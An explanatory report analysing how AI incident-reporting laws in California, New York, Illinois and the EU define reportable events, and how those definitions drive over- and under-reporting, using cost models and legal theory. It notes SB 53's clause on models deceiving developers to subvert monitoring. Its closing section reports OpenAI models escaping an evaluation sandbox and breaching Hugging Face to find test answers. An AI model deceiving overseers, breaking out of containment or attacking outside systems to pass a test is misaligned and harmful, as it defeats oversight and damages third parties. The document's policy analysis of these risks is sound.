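# How Legal Definitions of AI Incidents Cause Over-Reporting and Under-Reporting

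## What incident definitions do, and what counts as over- and under-reporting

An AI incident reporting law requires companies that build or supply artificial intelligence to notify a public authority when certain things go wrong. The European Union adopted such a requirement in 2024 as part of its AI Act, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025, and New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in January 2027. Each law contains an *incident definition*, the statutory wording that determines which events a company must report, usually within days, and which it may lawfully keep to itself.

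The duty to report exists because companies know of events that authorities cannot see. A developer has the logs of what its models did, runs the monitoring software and is the first to learn when a model bypasses a safeguard or an intruder copies its files. Without these sources, a government office learns of an event when somebody reports it or the damage becomes public. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers called timely reporting essential so that authorities hear promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists early warning first among the aims of the EU duty, followed by accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey defends mandated transparency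 as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

A definition can defeat that purpose by causing under-reporting or over-reporting. *Under-reporting* means that the authority does not receive reports of events it needs to know about. *Over-reporting* means that companies send reports that the law does not require or that are of no use to the authority. Lawmakers who correct one problem can easily cause the other, since a wider definition usually covers more trivial events along with the important ones.

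Most incident definitions are lists of conditions, called *limbs*, and an event that meets any one of them is reportable. A limb has a *threshold*, the amount of harm or risk at which the duty to report begins, such as one injured person or a billion dollars of damage. A *harm-based limb* applies only when a stated harm has happened, while a *risk-based limb* applies when an event shows increased danger, even if no harm followed. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a powerful model (the numerical parameters that determine what it does) but has not yet used them. The developer would not have to report the theft under a harm-based limb, but might have to under a risk-based one.

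### The state definitions

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its reportable event is the *critical safety incident*, which has four limbs in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
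2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines that term, materializes and causes harm.
3. Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury because of a loss of control over a frontier model.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

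*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

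The limbs on weights and on loss of control require that somebody be hurt, though one injured person is enough. The catastrophe limb also requires harm, and on its natural reading the harm must be as large as the definition of catastrophic risk describes. Deception is therefore the only risk-based limb. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a risk-based clause determines whether an event is reportable before any harm occurs. All the conditions of the deception limb must be met, so it does not cover a model that openly ignores an instruction, which has deceived nobody, or one that deceives a customer, since the target must be the developer.

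California's lawmakers chose the harm requirement deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The harm requirement fits poorly with the law's findings, which justify the reporting duty by the need to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that *may* threaten the public. Three of the definition's four parts apply only after harm has occurred. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen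 the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Published summaries disagree about whether property damage counts because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The reporting duty uses the Business and Professions Code wording above. The whistleblower protections use a different definition, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*. Its clause on model weights also covers theft or tampering that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and its clauses refer to foundation models, which are general-purpose models regardless of the computing power used to train them. A summary in the National Law Review presents the Labor Code wording as the Act's definition.

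If thieves used stolen weights to take $10 million from bank accounts and injured nobody, the event would match the Labor Code wording, but the developer would not have to report it under the provision on weights. The whistleblower chapter does not close this gap, because it uses the term "critical safety incident" to identify the employees whom the law protects, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. What these employees may disclose depends on separate tests: a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act.

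New York began with a broader definition. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally defined *critical harm* as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, which a large developer's frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human committed it. A reportable *safety incident* was either critical harm itself or an event of one of four other kinds:

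- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behavior that no user requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access to or escape of a model's weights;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Events on this list counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of model weights could still have been reportable before anyone misused them. Because a company could have had to report an event that caused no casualties, the figure of 100 casualties, twice California's, is a poor measure of how much the first RAISE Act covered.

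Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with legislators to change the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which quotes the memorandum. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York Legislature's replacement text repeals the first definition and adopts California's four limbs almost word for word, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

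Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It draws in significant part on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A common standard gives companies consistency, but it also means that an event California's wording misses will probably go unreported in New York and Illinois too.

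### The European definition

The EU sets much lower thresholds than the states do, but every category in its definition requires that harm has occurred. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

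The words "directly or indirectly" make the definition broad. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI tool that misreads a medical image has indirectly caused harm if a doctor relies on it and makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. Serious harm to health can include a condition that requires a hospital stay, and harm to one patient is enough. For property, the cost of repair or the loss in value should exceed 5% of the purchase price, though the amount alone is not decisive. The test for infrastructure is stricter because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. An AI failure that cut power to a city for a day might well be serious, but it would not meet this test if engineers restored the supply without lasting damage.

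Limb (c) has no qualifier such as "serious", so read literally it could cover any breach of an anti-discrimination rule in which an AI system played a part. The Commission proposes a narrower reading, under which only infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights are reportable. It is concerned about over-reporting, because without a filter authorities would receive information about incidents they don't need to act on or know about.

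The EU definition leaves out the *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues group it with definitions based on realised harm, in contrast to public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which also accepts near-harm events. A theft of model weights that has so far harmed nobody would therefore tend to fall outside both the European and Californian definitions, even though the European thresholds are lower.

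Two reporting duties use the definition in Article 3(49). Article 73 applies to providers of *high-risk AI systems*, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 55 applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Act's class for the most capable models, who report to the AI Office within the Commission. The draft guidance covers only Article 73. The Commission took comments on it until 7 November 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version, so the draft's narrow reading of the fundamental-rights part of the definition is still a proposal.

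### Deadlines, penalties and what is in force

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Confidentiality | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | $1 million per violation | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
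| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if the same imminent risk exists | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymized annual summary from 2028 | No; starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No; postponed |
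| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Same protection as under Article 73 | Yes, since August 2025 |

Illinois will require incident reports to its emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, a year before the state's rules on audits and safety frameworks take effect.

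Only one of the three state duties, California's, therefore binds companies in December 2026. New York is preparing to enforce its own duty. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in mid-November that Attorney General Letitia James had announced an enforcement unit and that the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the Article 73 duty, but the EU has since postponed its obligations for high-risk systems.

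The amended RAISE Act also has much smaller penalties than the first version, which allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and did not report a critical safety incident would break the law without risking this fine.

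The event that starts the reporting deadline differs too. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert from Wiley, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days, but when the count begins may matter as much. California counts from "discovering" the incident. New York also counts from when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which leaves less room to delay reporting by keeping an internal inquiry open.

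### Why an authority does not hear of an event

Under-reporting has three causes, which need different remedies. A *scope gap* exists where the definition leaves out an event, so companies can lawfully choose not to report it. In California, for example, the theft of model weights does not meet the part of the definition written for it until someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A larger fine would not help, because the state would learn of the theft only if the definition were reworded or the company volunteered the information.

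*Unlawful silence* occurs when an event meets the definition and the company knows about the event but does not report it. This is what most people think of as concealment. Penalties, inspections and protection for employees who speak up all address this behavior.

Companies also under-report because they fail to notice incidents. A company cannot report a deceptive model that its monitoring has missed, and under SB 53 its 15 days to report have not begun. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure is evidence of large gaps in automated detection, but it doesn't show how many incidents go unnoticed, because someone had noticed every incident in the analysis. Cloud operations are also a different setting from a model that is trying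 to hide what it does. Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of an incident may be scattered among a developer, a cloud provider and the businesses that build on the model, with no single company seeing all of them. New York's "reasonable belief" standard puts pressure on developers that have the facts but delay reporting, though it does little about developers that never collected the facts.

When a law's wording is unclear, so is the border between a scope gap and unlawful silence. SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and it gives no measure for a "materially increased" risk. A company engages in *strategic narrowing* when it reads or classifies an event so that it falls outside an unclear definition. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether such a company has broken the law.

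### What makes a report surplus

Over-reporting also has more than one meaning. A report can be legally unnecessary, because no part of the definition required it, or practically unnecessary, because the authority learns nothing useful from it. The two often overlap. For example, a company's lawyers may report a routine malfunction because they cannot rule out that it meets the definition and would rather take up an official's time than risk a fine. Over-reporting to avoid a penalty is *defensive reporting*.

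But a report can be very valuable even when the law doesn't require it. If a Californian developer volunteered that someone had stolen its model's weights, with nobody hurt so far, the state would learn of the kind of emerging risk that the findings in SB 53 describe. SB 53 also encourages voluntary reports of incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. A report can also be expected by regulators and turn out to have little value. Under the EU draft guidance, a provider that cannot yet tell whether an infrastructure disruption is irreversible should file an initial report within two days. Some of those disruptions will turn out to be easy to repair, but the provider will still have done what the Commission expects.

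So the number of legally unnecessary reports is a bad measure of how well a definition works. It is better to ask whether the event was worth knowing about. The Commission's explanation of its filter provides a workable test, which is whether the incident calls for action or awareness on the authority's part. Officials can disagree about the answer, and an office with three analysts will set a higher threshold than one with thirty.

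### Precision and recall

Two ratios from statistics measure the two errors. *Precision* is the share of reports received that concern events worth knowing about, and over-reporting in the practical sense lowers it. *Recall* is the share of events worth knowing about that companies report, and under-reporting lowers it.

In a hypothetical year, 40 events worth knowing about occur. The authority receives 50 reports, 20 of which each concern a different one of these events. Precision is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Recall is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

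Now suppose the legislature restricts the definition to events that have injured someone. The authority receives 5 reports, all on events worth knowing about. Precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 12.5% because 35 of the 40 events go unreported. A very broad and vague definition might instead produce 400 reports covering 36 of the events. Recall would be 90% and precision 9%, and the staff would have to read about eleven reports to find one that mattered. If they could not keep up, some of the 36 would go unread, and the authority would learn of fewer than 90% of the events.

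The 20 events missing in the first case can be divided by cause. If 12 fell into a scope gap, companies unlawfully withheld 3 and companies failed to notice 5, perfect enforcement would recover 3 events and raise recall from 50% to 57.5%. Extending the definition to the 12 would instead raise it to 80%, provided that companies complied. The 30 useless reports can be divided in a similar way. If companies sent 24 of them defensively and the law required the other 6, clearer wording could eliminate the 24, but companies would have to keep sending the 6 until the legislature changed a limb of the definition or raised a threshold.

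Both ratios depend on what counts as one event, which the laws leave largely open. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs, or when one model's failure spreads across many separate deployments. If a biased recruitment system turned away qualified applicants at 200 employers, 200 separate reports would all concern an event worth knowing about, so precision would be high, even though an official might learn nearly everything from the first few.

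Recall is also much harder to observe. An authority can estimate precision by reviewing its reports, but to calculate recall it would need to know about events that nobody reported, and for that it depends on journalists, researchers, whistleblowers and the public. California partly provides for this through a portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low number of incidents could mean that little went wrong in 2026, or that most of what went wrong met none of the four limbs.

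## How a company decides whether to report

California's first annual count will also depend on what companies did with the events they were unsure about. For each of these, a company can compare the cost of a report with the cost it risks by staying silent. A simple model needs four quantities:

- *s*, the chance that an authority would later hold the event reportable;
- *d*, the chance that the event comes to light anyway;
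- *F*, the penalty for silence;
- *K*, the net cost of reporting, which includes staff time and whatever scrutiny, publicity and lawsuits the report adds to what the company would have faced in any case.

A silent company pays the penalty only if the event comes to light and the authority holds it reportable. If those two chances are independent, the expected penalty is s × d × F. A company that only minimises cost therefore reports when

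s × d × F > K,

which is the same as saying that it reports when s is above a cut-off, s\* = K/(dF).

If F is $1 million, the maximum in California, and d is 0.3, a company that stays silent about a clearly reportable event can expect to lose $300,000 on average. If a report costs $20,000, s\* is about 0.07, and the company reports events that its lawyers think the law probably doesn't cover. If a report costs $200,000, s\* is about 0.67, so the lawyers have to be fairly confident that an event is reportable before the company reports it. At $2 million, s\* is about 6.7, and since no probability exceeds 1, the company doesn't report even clear cases. Better detection would not help, because a company certain to be caught would still lose only $1 million by staying silent.

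Suppose an industry has 900 doubtful events, and s, the chance that the law requires a report, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. Suppose also that the industry's lawyers estimate s accurately. The law then requires the industry to report 450 of the events.

| Cost of a report (K) | Reports sent | Required by law | Not required | Reportable events withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 840 | 448 | 392 | 2 |
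| $200,000 | 300 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| $2 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

When reports are cheap to file, the authority misses almost no events, but the law required only about half of the reports it receives. When a report costs $200,000, a much larger share of the reports are legally required, but the authority misses 200 events.

### What goes into the cost of a report

SB 53 affects K in both directions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its public-records exemption limits the publicity a report can bring. But the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and the Act does not stop a plaintiff from demanding a report in a lawsuit.

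A report can also expose a different offence. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework faces the same maximum penalty of $1 million as one that fails to report. Suppose preparing a report costs $20,000, and an investigation of the event would have a 20% chance of proving such a failure and leading to the full penalty. The expected loss from an investigation is then $200,000. The company would face 30% of this expected loss even if it stayed silent, so reporting adds the other 70%, or $140,000. This raises K from $20,000 to $160,000 and the cut-off from 0.07 to 0.53. A safe harbour, a rule that shields companies that report from some penalties, could remove this added cost.

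Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so d has to include the chance of a lawsuit as well as the chance of discovery. If 30% of withheld events surfaced and the Attorney General sued over half of those, d would be 0.15 and every cut-off would double, so a report costing $200,000 would no longer be worth sending even in a clear case.

### What a larger fine changes

The cut-off is inversely proportional to the fine. Illinois will have the same maximum penalties as New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the limit of 3% of a model provider's worldwide turnover exceeds the fixed limit of €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 3% limit is €300 million.

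The table below gives s\* for each maximum fine, with d still at 0.3 and K in the same currency as the fine.

| Maximum fine (F) | K = 20,000 | K = 200,000 | K = 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 7% | 67% | never reports |
| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | 2% | 22% | never reports |
| $10 million (SB 53 before amendment) | 0.7% | 7% | 67% |
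| €15 million (EU, smaller provider) | 0.4% | 4% | 44% |
| €300 million (EU, turnover of €10 billion) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

A company facing the largest of these fines would pay €2 million to report an event with a one-in-forty chance of being reportable, but in California it would not pay that much to report an event that was certain to be reportable. Two of the amendments to SB 53 listed in the California Assembly analysis also made companies less likely to report. Lowering the maximum fine raised the cut-off tenfold, and requiring harm reduced s to almost nothing for many events in which nobody was hurt.

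These are maximum fines, though, and a company will expect to pay less. The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A provider that followed a defensible reading of an unclear term might avoid a fine. In the EU, s is therefore the chance that the Commission finds both that the event was reportable and that the provider was at least negligent. If the first chance is 40% and the second, given the first, is 25%, s is 10%, which is still above every EU cut-off in the table except the 44%. California has no equivalent defence for a failure to report, because its Act's exception for reasonable, good-faith conduct covers only false or misleading statements.

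### The same wording in two industries

The wording of an incident definition mainly affects s. Whether vague wording produces too many reports or too few depends on the existing cut-off, which differs between industries.

Suppose two industries face the same $1 million fine and the same 30% chance of discovery. In the first, firms have large compliance departments that file reports every week, and a report costs $20,000. In the second, reports are rare, each one attracts questions from officials, and the cost is $200,000. Both industries are subject to the same vague definition, under which lawyers give every doubtful event a 40% chance of being reportable. Firms in the first industry report all of these events because 40% is above their cut-off of 7%. Firms in the second report none because their cut-off is 67%.

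Suppose the legislature then clarifies the wording. Of every 100 doubtful events, 40 now have a 97% chance of being reportable and the other 60 have a 2% chance, so the average is still 40%. Both industries report the 40 and withhold the 60. The first industry's reports fall from 100 to 40, while the second's rise from 0 to 40, so an observer who saw only one industry would draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of clearer wording. In a third industry, where a report cost $2 million, the clarification would not change which events companies report.

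Frontier AI developers probably resemble the second industry more than the first. There are few of them, and reporting to the state that a model had deceived its developer would not be routine. But nobody has published estimates of K for AI incidents, and a developer that expected California to keep its report confidential might estimate K to be quite low.

### Uncertain legal standards

Economists found in the 1980s that vague law can cause both over-compliance and under-compliance. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) studied a company that does not know exactly what a court will consider illegal. The published article is Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. One example in the working paper is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. Running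 more trains or spending less on spark arresters increases both the railway's profits and the risk of fire.

Let x be the level of risk, B(x) the company's benefit and L(x) the expected harm to others. The best level for society, x\*, is the one at which a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit, so that B′(x\*) = L′(x\*). If the court's limit is known to be x\*, the company complies exactly. If the limit is uncertain, let q(x) be the chance that it turns out to be below x, which would make the company liable for the full harm. Its expected profit is B(x) − q(x)L(x), and at x\* a little more risk changes that profit at the rate

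[1 − q(x\*)] L′(x\*) − q′(x\*) L(x\*).

The term in L′(x\*) is positive because the company might escape liability, so it does not bear all of the extra harm and has an incentive to take too much risk. The term in L(x\*) is negative because more caution raises the company's chance of paying nothing. If this second effect is larger, the company overcomplies.

Court errors do not cancel out, even when they are equally likely in both directions. In a case that Calfee and Craswell work through, where harm is proportional to risk and the possible limits are symmetric around x\*, companies usually overcomply. They undercomply only when x\* is very close to zero. When the official standard changes, companies move in the same direction but generally by less, under the conditions that Calfee and Craswell set out.

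A company's decision depends heavily on the penalty for a *slight* violation. If a liable company pays only for the harm above the legal limit, a slight violation costs it almost nothing, so it has no reason for extra caution and uncertainty can only lead to undercompliance. Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a company that withholds a borderline event might expect a fine of $50,000 rather than the maximum of $1 million. With d at 0.3, the expected penalty is at most $15,000, which is less than the cost of even a $20,000 report. Companies in California therefore have less reason to report defensively than they would under a flat $1 million fine.

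The proof assumes that companies maximise profit, are neutral towards risk, have the same costs and benefits, and can adjust their behavior by small degrees. Reporting a given event is a yes-or-no decision, but a company can adjust how much doubt it tolerates before it reports, so the result carries over by analogy. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion strengthens overcompliance when liable companies pay for the full harm. A general counsel who would lose their job over a fine, but not over a wasted report, will likewise send some reports that s\* alone would not justify.

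Economists who study deterrence have traditionally recommended setting a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell found that this rule is often wrong when the law is uncertain, but that it holds in some cases, including a choice between two options. If silence about a reportable event costs the public $3 million and the chance of discovery is 30%, the right fine is $10 million, the figure that California's lawmakers removed.

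Uncertainty also harms companies. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that this is why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they add that uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that the authority is more likely to act the further a firm departs from what the law requires. If AI developers think the same way, some would prefer a broader definition with clear limits to a narrower one they cannot interpret.

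*Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, offers an alternative to the deterrence model and reaches a more definite conclusion: lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions. It also finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. In incident reporting, estimates of s would then drift downwards as law firms learn which omissions the authority ignores. As a remedy, the article suggests that the regulator clarify the law or keep reminding companies that it is still ambiguous.

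### Rules, standards and legal advice

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes *rules*, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from *standards*, whose content an official or judge sets afterwards when applying them. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for those who judge them later. People are more likely to act in line with a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

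The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how many events companies will have to check against the definition. If turning a standard into a rule costs $1 million in research and consultation, and the rule saves $20,000 of legal review per event, the work pays for itself after 50 events. A definition that covers many ordinary products, as the EU's does, could reach that number quickly. Critical safety incidents should be much rarer, so a standard may be cheaper for California, although a single wrongly withheld report could matter more than all the legal fees.

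Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is settled from how detailed the law is. This explains why SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can be highly detailed and still leave a company in doubt. The definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and a company learns what that means only when somebody applies it. Adding figures to a definition does not move s closer to 0 or 1 if the doubt is about something else.

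The analysis assumes that compliance costs are public information, but for incident reports they mostly are not. A developer knows far better than the state what a report would cost it, so lawmakers cannot easily tell which row of the first table applies.

### Rewards for coming forward

Another line of theory starts with people who know they have broken the law. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. Suppose an offender has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, an expected loss of $300,000. If the authority sets the fine for anyone who comes forward at just under $300,000, offenders report themselves, and the offence remains almost as unattractive as before. This saves the authority the work of detecting them. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as a benefit that people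 who report face a certain sanction instead of a risk.

In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, as in the cost model, people report when coming forward costs less than silence is expected to. But the authority in their scheme sets the cost of coming forward, whereas much of K is outside a regulator's control. A regulator can waive a fine, but it can't prevent press coverage or a lawsuit. The scheme also deals with people who know they have done something sanctionable, while SB 53 penalises silence about incidents, which need not be offences. If a thief used a developer's stolen weights to hurt someone, the developer may have broken no rule, so there would be no fine to reduce in exchange for a report.

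In Feess and Walzl's model in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, offenders also receive private information after the act about how likely they are to be caught, and only then decide whether to come forward. A developer is in much the same position, because it knows whether an outside victim has the logs or only three of its own engineers noticed.

This weakens early warning, because a company that minimises its costs withholds the events that only it knows about, which are the main reason for having a reporting duty. If an event has s = 0.5, the fine is $1 million and a report costs $200,000, the company reports only if d is above 0.4. The authority therefore hears about the events that were most likely to become public anyway, though it still gains time and detail from these reports.

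### Motives that the model leaves out

Some companies report because the law requires it, however unlikely a fine is. Let m be the amount a company would pay to avoid knowingly breaking the law. The company then reports when s × (dF + m) is greater than K. With K at $200,000 and m at $300,000, the cut-off for s falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The formula multiplies m by s because few people feel bound by a rule that probably doesn't apply to them. A sense of duty therefore has the most effect when the definition clearly covers the incident.

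The public may condemn a company for hiding an event even if it had no legal duty to report it. If discovery would cost the company R in lost trust, the company reports when sdF + dR is greater than K. At d = 0.3 and R = $700,000, dR is $210,000, which justifies a report that costs $200,000 even when s is zero. Companies may therefore volunteer events that fall into a scope gap if they fear discovery. If a victim is about to go public, d is close to 1 and K is also smaller, since the publicity will come whether or not the company reports.

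Ignorance of the law is harder to fit into the model, which assumes that somebody recognised the event as possibly reportable and estimated the odds. An engineer who has never heard of the definition does neither, so a larger fine changes nothing unless it leads the company to train its staff. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the economics of enforcement, *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), treats imperfect knowledge of sanctions as a separate topic. SB 53 requires developers to tell employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents about their whistleblower rights, and it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to such incidents. Neither requirement guarantees that the employee on shift will recognise an incident. The model also takes the company's knowledge as given, although a reporting duty can discourage a company from investigating.

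These objections rule out the exact cut-offs. The least believable prediction is that no company will report even a clear case when K exceeds F, because duty and reputation both matter most in clear cases. The predictions about direction are more believable. Companies that know the law should still report less when reporting costs more, and the same vague wording should still have opposite effects where reporting costs differ enough. Reports should still come disproportionately from events that were likely to come to light, because fear for a company's reputation strengthens that pattern.

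California exempts smaller frontier developers from the civil penalty, which offers a way to test how much the fine matters. F is zero for these companies, so the cost model predicts that they never report. If one does report, it must have a motive other than avoiding the fine. But the state will anonymize and aggregate the reports in its published summaries, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether any came from smaller developers.

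## Catastrophic thresholds and the reports they exclude

A high threshold can prevent reports before a company weighs any costs. If an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, s is close to zero for almost everything that goes wrong at an AI developer, and neither a larger fine nor a cheaper filing process will change that. Critics of catastrophic thresholds add that the few reports such a law does produce are of little use. They argue that events above the threshold are very rare and that those that happen become public at once. If both claims are true, the authority receives almost no reports, and each one concerns an event it already knew about.

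Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the reporting duty in the state AI laws gives the government and the public no new information if companies report only massive damage or loss of life.

In SB 53, the argument applies in full only to the catastrophe clause. The clauses on weights and loss of control require just one injury, which could easily stay out of the news, or make the news without anyone knowing that an AI model was involved. The state could therefore learn something from reports under those two clauses, but neither covers an event that injures nobody, however alarming.

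### What a year without reports shows

Suppose that events meeting the catastrophe limb happen independently and at a steady rate, averaging one every 20 years. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^(−1/20), or about 95%. The state should therefore expect no such reports in a given year, even if the technology is considerably more dangerous than this rate implies.

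| Average frequency of qualifying events | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Once in 20 years | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| Once in 10 years | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| Once in 2 years | 60.7% | 0.7% |

An official might think it equally likely that catastrophic incidents happen once in 20 years or once in 10. After a year without reports, the official should raise the probability of the lower frequency from 50% to 51.2%. To be 95% confident that such incidents happen no more often than once in 20 years, the state would need about 60 years without one.

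A count of zero is equally poor evidence that companies obey the law. The chance of a year without reports would be 95.1% if companies reported every qualifying event, 97.5% if they hid half of them, and 100% if they hid them all, so nobody could tell from a single year's figures which of these was happening.

A lower threshold produces enough reports for officials to learn from. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are 200 lesser events with the same causes, or ten a year, and that if catastrophes become twice as common, so do the lesser events. A year with ten reports is about 21 times as likely if the average is still ten as it is if the average has doubled to 20. The official who started out 50% sure that the danger had not doubled would now be 96% sure. This works only if the lesser events share causes with the catastrophes and companies report a steady proportion of them. If that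 proportion changes, a rise in reports might only mean that companies had become better at filing them.

Once in 20 years is an illustrative figure, since there is no record from which to estimate the real frequency, which is also unlikely to stay constant. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, expects incidents such as unauthorized access to outside databases to become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. If so, past years without incidents would be even weaker evidence about the next year. The report also says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, but a limb that produces one report in 20 years would provide very little.

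### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a *sandbox*, a computing environment with no route to the open internet. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

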